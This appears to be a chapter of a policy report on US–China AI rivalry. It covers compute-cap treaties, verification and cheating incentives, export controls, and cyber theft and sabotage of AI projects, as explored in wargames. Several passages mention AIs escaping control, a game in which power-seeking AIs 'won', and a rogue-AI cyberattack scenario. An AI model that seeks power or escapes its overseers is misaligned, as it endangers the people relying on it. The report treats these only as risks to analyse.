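The country leading in AI usually gives up more by accepting inspections and compute limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a strict compute cap, concedes that the United States would lose its technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It still recommends signing, on the grounds that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

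How much a limit disadvantages the follower depends on where it is set. If the cap is somewhat above the leader's best model, the follower can reach it and the two end up level. A freeze on everything both sides now own would keep the follower in second place.

Detailed proposals tend to combine these offers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario based on a recommendation called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and make all AI research public. The two governments also jointly control the supply of new chips and audit each other's data centers, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary of an interview about the plan that each country would still regulate its own companies while the others verified what they did, so it would not be a joint project.

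### Agreements in Intelligence Rising

Teams in Intelligence Rising seldom reached such an agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that the two states often started negotiating only in the endgame, when someone was close to radically transformative AI. Under time pressure, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. When they did draft a rushed agreement, a party often broke it, and the game ended in cyber or military conflict within minutes.

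In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. The facilitator could then use an optional rule called a defection check. He asked each party in secret whether it would comply with the treaty or try to cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be, which depended on how much effort the teams had put into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity tried to cheat. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before the safety research is complete, then secretly advances them anyway.

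Each team had only two policy actions per turn, so verification competed with everything else it wanted to do. The facilitators say teams rarely prioritized audits. A team that had skipped them would be told at the check that cheating was easy, and could guess that its partners were being told the same. Even a team that preferred to comply then had a reason to cheat, since it might otherwise be the only one complying.

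Cheating by at least one party can be common even when each party is unlikely to cheat. A treaty between two states and two companies has four parties. If each independently had a 16 percent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in about half of all games, and at 30 percent, in about three quarters. Most parties may therefore have meant to comply, though a single violation may be enough to ruin a treaty on radically transformative AI.

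The check may also have encouraged cheating. Asking players whether they wish to defect could give them the idea, and late in a game they have few turns left to face the consequences. But teams often secretly broke public commitments without any prompting, so the check didn't create the habit.

The facilitators found that pausing before reaching the top level often led to a better ending, although they thought such caution was perhaps unrealistic. Teams were apparently less willing to pause once they were ready to deploy radically transformative AI. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team at that point the choice of waiting because of imminent safety concerns, and no team ever took it.

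Agreements also had to survive American elections, which took place every two turns and were decided by a dice roll. Replacing a Democratic president with a Republican one usually disrupted agreements severely. This is weak evidence about real Republicans, because most players came from Europe or the United States, and even the Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of the two parties. It is more useful as a reminder that Chinese leaders have to consider how long the United States will keep to an agreement.

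### Guarantees of autonomy

Over the years, the three facilitators came to see a guarantee of autonomy as "critical to success" in any game where a single AI system would end up dominant. They reason that the trailing state expects the winner's AI to spread the winner's values and perhaps end the trailing state's independence. Its leaders then see deployment as a threat to their state's existence and feel justified in attacking first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw strong safety work fail because the trailing state started a conflict for this reason.

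A pause or a cap on computing power does not address this fear, because each only delays the day when somebody wins. A believable promise that the loser would keep its autonomy would make losing bearable. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, themselves grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially where an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

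China might promise to let Western states build their own advanced AI even if it gets there first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask what would stop China from breaking that promise after winning, which is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. They propose building the promise into the AI system itself and letting outsiders check during development that the safeguards are really there. China would then have to open its most sensitive national security project to its rivals, which is much more than an ordinary inspection right requires.

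The two sides would also have to settle what autonomy includes. If Western states had to rely on a Chinese system, they might get its censorship along with its benefits. Taiwan would be even harder to settle. Beijing regards the island as part of China, so a clause protecting every state's autonomy would reopen the dispute over whether Taiwan is a state.

The facilitators had good evidence for the problem, since they watched trailing teams decide to attack. They offer much less evidence for the remedy, because they don't report how many games included a guarantee or compare how those games ended with how the others did.

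### A cautious America and a cautious China

Whether a pause is possible may depend on who asks for it. One player described taking part in two of the AI Futures Project's variant games. In the first, the American leadership was unusually cautious and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, China's leadership was the cautious one, and it considered American dominance through AI as unacceptable as a catastrophe. The other players acted roughly as they would expect their real counterparts to. China never got a pause. It couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. Missiles destroyed data centers during the game, and the AIs won easily.

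The player attributes the difference to what each side could expect without a deal. The United States had far more computing power and would probably win a race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China would probably lose the race and face the same risk, so it had reason to accept almost any American offer that left it a share of the future. But China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned.

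Suppose, as an illustration, that the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points. If the two countries race, America wins 80 and China gets 20, but there is a one-in-four chance that the AI escapes control and both get nothing. On average, racing is worth 60 to America and 15 to China. A pause that removed the danger would leave all 100 points to share. A worried American president should accept anything over 60 and a Chinese leader anything over 15, so they have 25 points to bargain over.

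Suppose the president doesn't believe in the danger. He expects 80 from racing and won't take less. China, which does believe in it, could still get a pause by settling for something between 15 and 20. But the Chinese team in the second game had ruled out American dominance. If it insisted on 30, the two demands would add up to 110 and make a deal impossible, even though China would do worse without one.

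Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that China could have played more aggressively and sought a deal early. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, so the Chinese team had little time. This is a fair point, because a year or two earlier the outcome of the race would have been less certain, America would have expected less than 80 from it, and a Chinese offer might have looked better.

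The comparison isn't clean, because the AI in the second game was very power-seeking within some ethical limits, which probably made the AIs' victory easier. The explanation is convincing mainly because it follows from the two sides' positions and doesn't depend on anyone having played badly.

### When cheating pays

A government that has signed a deal must still decide whether to keep it. Call the gain from undetected cheating G, and the loss if caught L, both measured against honest compliance. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings on average

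(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G / (G + L)

If G and L are both 1, the other side needs a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat. Late in a race, a few months of secret work might decide the outcome, so G could be 9 while L is still 1. The required chance is then 90 percent. At 80 percent, a cheater would be caught four times out of five and still come out ahead on average, because 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.

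*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a monitoring system, states a similar condition. It uses the cryptographic concept of a covert adversary, who cheats only if nobody will notice. Because such a cheater has to stay hidden every time, inspectors can check small random samples instead of everything.

Repeating inspections takes time, though. If each inspection has an independent 20 percent chance of finding a violation, four inspections raise the overall chance above 50 percent, but raising it above 90 percent takes eleven. At one a month, eleven inspections would take longer than the nine months the second AI Futures game allowed. Real inspections also aren't independent, because inspectors who miss a hiding place once will often miss it again.

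The alternative is to raise L, the loss from being caught. If that loss were also 9, the required chance of detection would fall back to 50 percent. But late in a race, the most likely punishment is that the other side resumes racing, with the cheater already ahead. The defections near the end of Intelligence Rising games fit this pattern, since a large prize was close and little time remained to retaliate.

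A government that fears AI enough to sign a pause may still break it. Fear reduces G, but it also leads governments to agree on a lower limit, and a model slightly above that limit may seem safe enough to build in secret and still give an advantage.

A monitoring system must also avoid accusing honest governments. Suppose one party in ten cheats, and a test catches 90 percent of cheaters but also flags 10 percent of honest parties. Half of its alarms would then be false. *A system overview* warns that an agreement will soon collapse if every technical fault counts as a deliberate violation, but that cheaters have less to fear if they can blame a malfunction. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on how to determine whether an alarm resulted from error or malice.

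### Finding hidden chips

Agreements limit computing power because it is easier to observe than the dangers of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but the dangers are too poorly understood, so the practical goal is to prevent large training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, and that computing power is one of the most promising things to check instead.

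*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' job into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. The first two look manageable because inspectors can shut down a monitored building as a last resort, and very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need. As sites get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail.

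The size of a site is measured in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. One program that searched satellite images found every data center above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

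This assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for even after more work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise expects inspectors to struggle with data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

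How much this matters depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a certain number of calculations, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a factor of a thousand. If each hidden chip manages 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, a site would reach the two limits in roughly these times:

| Size of hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
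|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |

Under the strictest cap, a month of computing at a site that looks like a supermarket from above could break the treaty. The loosest cap is far easier to police, but it permits much larger models. It also gets weaker with time, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability with fewer calculations.

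Koopmanschap and Barten address only technical feasibility, and their figure of 10,000 chips rests on one open analysis that intelligence agencies might well improve on. They don't model how the United States and China would check each other, or what would happen after one caught the other in a violation. Leaving out the response to a violation matters a great deal for deterrence, because that response largely determines L.

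*Verification for International AI Governance* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort to install special monitoring hardware and build a data center that both sides trust. The two findings are compatible because monitoring hardware works only at sites a government has declared.

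The AI Futures Project believes its plan could tolerate some hidden chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Elsewhere it estimates a less than 10 percent chance that such a project would both stay hidden and move fast enough to win, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying.

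One reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating whatever happened to the covert project, because the deal would slow America down. But China would also get that slowdown by signing and complying, and would probably lose it if caught cheating. The slowdown therefore belongs in L and is a reason not to cheat. The objection does explain why a government that never meant to comply might want to sign.

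### Who keeps the lead

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even perfect verification can't produce a bargain if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. In his view, Plan A treats a shared interest as if it were a bargain that both sides would want to keep. The plan attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up, and eventually a place near the front, which he considers the concessions Washington is least likely to make. He argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

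This is mostly right, and it happened in the second AI Futures game, where no inspection scheme would have brought the two demands under 100 points. Verification can help in closer cases. If two governments have ten points to bargain over but each expects to lose six to the other's cheating, neither will sign. Good inspections could remove that fear and make the deal possible.

Friedman also asks why either state would stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He cites the Plan A team's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. *Introducing Plan A* points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance when the United States withdrew in May 2018, so better inspections would not have saved the deal.

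*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises Plan A's openness about how companies train their models but objects that it lacks procedures for making decisions after the signing. Under the plan, the two countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and at the same time. If American inspectors thought the next step was safe and Chinese inspectors didn't, both could have complete information about every data center and still have no way to settle the disagreement.

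Friedman would start with narrower obligations, including limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, and outside arbitration of disputes. These would require much less of the leader and let the two governments practice distinguishing malfunctions from cheating while little was at stake. But they would take years, and AI crisis exercises often begin when the players believe they have a year or less. A team in that position could still offer to let inspectors into one data center. The offer would be a costly signal and might gain a few weeks, but the rival would have to trust the team's word about the rest of the country's chips.

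## Export controls and sanctions

A team that can't get its rival to accept limits on computing power can try to stop chips from reaching that rival. An export control bars companies from selling certain goods or technology abroad without a license. Sanctions punish particular states, companies or people, for example by freezing their money. Either measure is economic coercion when a government uses or threatens it to change another government's behavior.

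Export controls and sanctions can be used for coercion or denial. An American team might cut off chip sales until China lets inspectors into its data centers, which is coercion. It might instead cut them off to delay China's progress to AGI, whether or not China admits inspectors. This is denial, and it gives the target little reason to comply.

Suppose regaining access to American chips is worth 30 points to China, and admitting inspectors would lose it 10. Complying is worthwhile only if China sees more than a one-in-three chance that sales will resume as a result. If the American team has made clear that it wants China to stay behind, that chance is close to zero. China will then keep the inspectors out and work on making its own chips. As it succeeds, the value of regaining access falls below 30, and the Americans lose their leverage.

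### Beyond the Brink

CSIS's *Beyond the Brink* (2019) describes two one-day simulations of a US-China trade war, held in March and May 2019, in which American players mixed the two aims. Former officials and trade experts played the two governments, though none of them was a Chinese expert or former official. A control group played every other country and decided the economic consequences. The teams could use 18 listed economic tools or invent others, but they could not take military action. Each simulation had two rounds, set six months apart, and each round ended with half an hour of compulsory face-to-face talks.

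In the first simulation, set in 2025, the American team wanted to change China's trade practices or, failing that, to cut Chinese high-tech companies off from American components. It tightened export controls on technology with military uses and formed a group on AI governance with seven allies. The Chinese team mostly declined to retaliate. It complained to the World Trade Organization, opened trade talks with other countries, and let its currency fall by 1.5 percent, although some members wanted a drop of 5 to 10 percent.

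At the first talks, China offered to join the American AI group, strengthen its patent law and loosen its rules on joint ventures. The American negotiators, who had expected defiance, read out their demands anyway, but by the end they agreed to give China time.

The truce broke down in the next round. The controllers announced that a former Apple employee now at the Chinese company Xiaomi had stolen technology, and the American team put 20 Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. By then most of the American players thought Beijing was stalling until it could manage without American technology. Just before the final talks, the American team opened trade negotiations with Taiwan, and the Chinese team threatened to walk out. Both sides declared victory. The Americans believed they had begun to separate the two countries' technology sectors, and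 the Chinese believed they were closer to self-reliance.

In the second simulation, set in 2021, the teams spent the first round competing for allies. Then China announced it would disclose its industrial subsidies. The American team took this as weakness, blocked imports from 48 Chinese technology companies and sanctioned the heads of three manufacturers. China held up American farm goods at its ports and put products from 47 American companies under review. Shortly before the last talks, the American team suspended a threatened 10 percent tariff, and China released the farm goods. The harsher American measures stayed in place, and the simulation ended in stalemate.

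The teams could trade away the tariff and the port delays because neither side cared much about them for their own sake. CSIS recommends "dual credibility", meaning that a government should convince its rival both that it will bear the losses of a conflict and that it will accept a compromise. The American teams managed only the first. In the second simulation, China made a concession and got heavier penalties, which is likely to discourage a rival from making another.

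CSIS also concludes that well-targeted measures can win meaningful concessions, because the Chinese players felt most threatened by bans on exports to particular technology companies. The order of events in the first simulation doesn't support this very well. China made its main offers before the Entity List decision, which looked more like denial than any other measure did, and CSIS records no comparable offers afterwards.

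The simulations' design caused some of the escalation. The controllers introduced political pressure to act whenever play slowed down. In the first simulation, they couldn't keep up with the teams' decisions, so extreme moves often went unpunished. Because the day ended soon after the Taiwan announcement, the American players never faced its consequences. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how players interpreted each other's offers than of how far a real trade war would escalate.

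### When the Chips Are Down

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran an online game about chips in April 2021. Thirty people from government, industry and civil society played the United States, China and Taiwan (CNAS, *When the Chips Are Down*, 2022). The scenario began in January 2025, after corrupted code had halted three factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. Production stopped for two months, and nobody knew whether the cause was a fault or a cyberattack.

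The teams then played four turns, each representing a year. They had to name a target and an intended effect for every action. For example, the Chinese team could attack the air filters of a particular factory to stop it making a particular chip. The organizers decided which actions succeeded and adjusted five measures, including public opinion, chip output and the financial health of each country's companies.

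According to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*, the Chinese team kept up restrictions on Taiwan's farm exports and tourism. It also bought stakes in TSMC and in foreign firms such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML to get preferential access to chips. It used military power alongside these measures or as a distraction from them. The American team tried to negotiate technology sharing and new chip factories outside Taiwan, but the talks failed and relations between the two partners suffered.

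CNAS (2022) reports that Taiwan wanted to remain the dominant chipmaker because it sees its factories as a "Silicon Shield" that gives other countries a reason to protect it. To Taipei, an American request to build factories elsewhere was a request to give up part of that shield, which makes this failure easy to understand. China could then use economic pressure to exploit the disagreement.

CNAS also found that neither the United States nor Taiwan could stop the coercion alone. That is plausible, but the rules favored this result by giving joint actions a better chance of success. The organizers ran the game only once and set out to study coercion short of war, so the game can't show whether such a contest would stay short of war. Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) objects to the emphasis on chips. An exercise built around TSMC will make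 TSMC look like the center of the dispute.

### How policy has moved since

Both games predate the US export controls of October 2022. In the 2019 game, the American players' strongest measure was a ban on exports to selected companies. The 2022 controls applied denial to a whole sector by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* calls them a comprehensive scheme to impair China's development of AI and supercomputing.

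The Chinese players in 2019 preferred informal pressure, such as port inspections and boycotts, that Beijing could deny was retaliation. During their quarrel with Japan, they considered cutting off exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, but rejected the idea as too harsh. In October 2025 the real Chinese government announced formal controls on rare earths that applied worldwide.

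The two governments soon traded some of these measures away. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China agreed to suspend the October controls and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026. That rule had extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on U.S. lists. Much as in the second CSIS simulation, each side gave up a measure it had only just introduced and could easily bring back.

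On October 16, 2026, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. For example, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It also covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but overseas customers could still use Chinese models through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

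The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The list is still a draft, although the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, suggests that the controls are already in force. Exporters have nonetheless had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

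The United States tightened its controls a month later. A rule that took effect on November 19 deals with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries instead of buying them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the aim the same way.

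Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that now requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, counted across linked sites, so the rule covers quite small operations. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

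The same rule restores earlier license requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, including China. It extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips might be diverted. It also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

Officials in both countries were still setting up the AI incident channel while chip controls were in place. The controls therefore haven't made contact impossible, though they may affect what either side is willing to say.

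### Slower, but still moving

The effect of export controls on a rival's AI program is harder to establish than the hostility they provoke. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that disruptions to the chip supply in Intelligence Rising tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and led to instability and mistrust. In their example, China blocks Taiwan's chip exports, American companies fall behind schedule, and the US response makes the world less stable, although the escalation is contained.

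The rules partly caused the slowdown. A team's research capacity was a single score covering researchers, data and chips, so a chip shortage alone was unlikely to halt a project. The designers later modeled computing power separately because a participant asked them to. The mistrust is better evidence because it came from the players. But the example involves a physical cutoff by China, which is much more violent than refusing to sell something, so a licensing rule might well cause less alarm.

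Real estimates also suggest that a country can be far behind in chips and still run a large project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argues that these totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough computing power for one laboratory to match the Americans. If Beijing gave half its chips to a single project, an American laboratory would need about 16 percent of all American chips to have as many, though American chips are better.

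Export controls give Beijing a reason to concentrate its chips. To an American intelligence analyst, that concentration would look a lot like a national program to win the AI race.

### A substitute for force or a reason to use it

The argument for export controls is that they are a safe substitute for more violent measures. A leading state that fears being overtaken will want to act as its rival catches up, and its other options include sabotage and bombing. A licensing rule doesn't kill anyone, and the government that issued it can withdraw it the next day. If the rule slows the rival enough, it also weakens the leader's motive for a preventive attack.

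Export controls give the state that is behind in AI more reason to strike early. Without access to chips, it can expect its position to get worse every year, while the missiles and ships it already has remain as useful as before. The expected loss may still never be large enough to justify a strike.

The best-known precedent is the American oil embargo on Japan in the summer of 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. Its leaders could estimate when their reserves would run out, and they attacked in December. Washington had mixed two aims there too, getting Japan out of China and limiting what the Japanese military could do.

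The comparison is limited because an army can still fight without new AI chips, whereas a fleet can't sail without oil. China also has nuclear weapons to protect it, and it has had ways around the controls. It can design its own chips, smuggle foreign ones or rent them abroad, so it has less need to gamble on a war. Each loophole that Washington closes therefore makes the controls more effective but less safe, because it leaves Beijing with fewer peaceful alternatives.

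China has not attacked over chips in the four years since the October 2022 controls. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming version of the counter-argument, because some restricted chips still reached China and Chinese leaders may not have thought AGI was close enough to be worth a war.

The games also can't establish whether losing chips makes a team more likely to attack. CSIS did not allow military moves, and CNAS played only one game. Trailing teams in Intelligence Rising did attack teams that were ahead, but the facilitators don't report whether they did so more often after losing chips.

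A controlled test like the one for hotlines would help here. Both sides would be free to use force in every game, but the American team could restrict chips in only half of them. If controls are a substitute for force, American teams without them should turn to sabotage and strikes more often. If controls strengthen the preventive motive, Chinese teams under them should attack more often, and sooner when the controls are tight. Both could be true, in which case the total number of attacks would matter most.

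The organizers could also give some of the Chinese teams written terms for getting the chips back, to separate coercion from denial. They should ask each Chinese team before every turn how strong it expects to be in two years. If the teams that attack had not become more pessimistic beforehand, something other than the preventive motive led them to attack.

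## Cyber theft and sabotage of rival AI projects

A trained model is a set of files that can be copied, so a Chinese team that has lost its supply of American chips can still try to steal the American model. A copy would bring the Chinese project much closer to the American one, though China might have too few chips to make full use of it. If the team can't copy the model, it can try to sabotage it.

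Players tend to use "cyber" for at least four different acts. Espionage collects information about a rival's project, such as how close it is to AGI, without interfering with it. Theft copies the model or the methods behind it for the thief to use. Covert sabotage slows or damages the project while hiding who did it, or even that anyone did. In open disruption, the attacker lets the victim know about the attack, usually to send a message.

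After a theft, the owner still has a working model and has lost only its lead. Covert sabotage delays the owner's project, and the owner may blame its own engineers. Open disruption also delays the project, but it makes the victim's government look weak if it does nothing.

Players have good reasons to treat all four as steps below war. Usually nobody dies, engineers can repair the damage, and the victim can pretend not to have noticed more easily than after a missile strike. Governments have also tolerated a lot of hacking already. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that cyberattacks are normal in international affairs, whereas physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the accepted rules.

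But a state may mistake a rival's spying for preparation for an attack and attack first, as *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains. Analysts worry most about a government discovering an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis. An intruder's purpose would be about as hard to determine in the computers used to train an AGI.

### The record before the AI games

Researchers studied cyber escalation in games well before anyone simulated a race for AGI, and their results were mostly reassuring. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) used simulations and surveys to ask whether cyber operations push leaders toward military force. They concluded that cyber operations do not, and that such operations offer leaders a way out of a crisis.

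The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes research that combined crisis games with a survey experiment. Players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby other governments. The survey presented a crisis to 800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent an offensive escalation.

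Members of the public who answer a survey may well overstate how readily a government would escalate. Answering a survey is much easier than advising a president, and Pauly found that officials were more cautious than students in nuclear games.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, raised a more serious objection. It called the claim that cyber options calm armed crises "extrapolations rather than direct findings", because the studies weren't designed to test it. If a team picks a mild cyber operation from a long list of options, we learn only that it wanted something mild. To learn whether the cyber option kept it from choosing an airstrike, we need to see what similar teams do without that option. In *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*, Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) later used an experimental wargame to study how decision makers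 react to cyber incidents and use cyber responses. As the title suggests, they think such responses can relieve the pressure to escalate.

The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a larger series, the International Crisis Wargame, with 580 players. Teams acted as the cabinet of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret cyber weapon against the rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a similar weakness. Teams that knew about their own weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Having the weapon was more dangerous, because confidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

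*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* similarly reports that, across the wider literature, studies of real events, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or during conflicts.

One weakness of this baseline is that attackers have mostly chosen mild operations. According to *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, most cyber operations so far have been deniable and below the threshold of armed conflict. Victims may have stayed calm because they had lost little. That could change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) expects AI to alter the characteristics that have kept most cyber activity tactical.

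### Cyber operations in Intelligence Rising

Cyber operations were routine from the start in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of models and research secrets among the most common events in all their games. Governments did most of the spying, but companies spied too. In one example, the Chinese government secretly enters Alphabet's systems, watches its research and takes some of it. In another, the American government and Microsoft jointly attack a secret project at China's Tencent. Teams also used older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees.

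Late in the game, the same kind of operation could decide who won. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the bloc that was behind in research could steal what it lacked. Companies and governments sometimes used one of their few actions to pool their defenses, but a theft could still succeed on a dice roll. Players who had neglected security learned near the end that a rival had their best work. In a few games, one side's cyber lead became so decisive that the game ended before anyone reached radically transformative AI.

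A theft on the final turn could lead to attacks or hurried negotiations. Sometimes nobody reacted, and both blocs deployed their systems. This was still dangerous, because each team that deployed had to make a separate safety roll, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending.

Suppose each system independently has a 70 percent chance of being safe, and a good ending requires every system to be safe. The chance of a good ending is then 70 percent with one system, 49 percent with two, and 34 percent with three. A thief may also have less time to adapt safety research to a system it didn't build. If the stolen copy has only a 50 percent chance of being safe, the chance that both it and the original are safe is 35 percent.

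The rules therefore partly explain the facilitators' finding that late cyber operations made a bad outcome more likely. They are reasonable, though, because each theft gives one more government an AI it could lose control of. The facilitators also consider failure to secure an AI project one of the most likely triggers of full-scale conventional or nuclear war near the end of a race, but they base this judgment on memory rather than a count of games.

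### Why the target may matter more than the means

The earlier cyber games and Intelligence Rising seem to contradict each other, perhaps only because the victims stood to lose different things. A government whose personnel files have been stolen is embarrassed and angry, but about as safe from its rival as before. If it loses the AI model it expected to win the race with, it may think it has lost the race.

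How much the victim can gain by retaliating also depends on what was attacked. A stolen personnel file cannot be recovered, but after the theft of a model, the victim can still try to stop the thief from using it, and that attempt becomes less useful with each day of delay. Sabotage creates similar urgency, because a leading country whose project has stopped can lose some of its lead while its ministers debate a response.

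Players may be right that hacking, as a method, breaks fewer norms than bombing. They may still be wrong to expect a mild response, because the victim's fear depends on what was attacked.

Timing is another possible explanation. Teams near the end of a game have few turns left to face the consequences of their actions, and they attacked each other for many reasons then. The facilitators' recollections aren't enough to separate the effect of timing from that of the higher stakes. If teams responded violently to the theft of a nearly finished AGI even in the second turn, that would suggest the stakes matter.

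Some players in RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario favored acquiring the Chinese AI system or disrupting it. These options conflict because the access used for theft is best kept hidden, and an attack is likely to reveal that access and end it. Taking a copy also leaves China with the system that worried the players. Nobody played China, so the discussions can't show how Beijing would have responded to either measure.

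### Robot Insurgency and the question of who did it

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a deadly cyberattack on the American side by an unknown party. According to Smith and colleagues, every group of players tried to identify the attacker, because each possible culprit called for a different response.

Players who considered China as the possible attacker said that such an attack would be an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI were responsible, the United States would have to work even more closely with Beijing, because both governments would need to lock down their networks quickly to stop it from spreading.

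The players saw that they could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. A group that had suspected China would have spent a week preparing to confront it before the second turn revealed that AI agents were to blame, and would then have needed its help.

Better intelligence would help, but it wouldn't settle every argument. Suppose mobilizing is worth 10 points if China is guilty, cooperating is worth 30 if a rogue AI is loose, and the wrong response is worth nothing. Mobilizing is then the better choice only if the chance that China is guilty is above 75 percent. If the two values are swapped, the threshold falls to 25 percent. Two advisers who agree that the chance is 50 percent could therefore recommend opposite responses because they disagree about which mistake would be worse.

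Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward stronger measures, even disruptive ones. Waiting for proof seems riskier to someone who expects another attack than to someone who thinks the attack is over.

The players looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military networks, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and drones. They also wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its owner and tell an accident from an attack.

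Sabotage of an AI project would be harder to attribute than the attack in Robot Insurgency, which was at least obviously an attack. If a training run failed, investigators would first have to determine whether anyone had sabotaged it. If someone had, China would be only one suspect. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing.

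### Mutual assured AI malfunction

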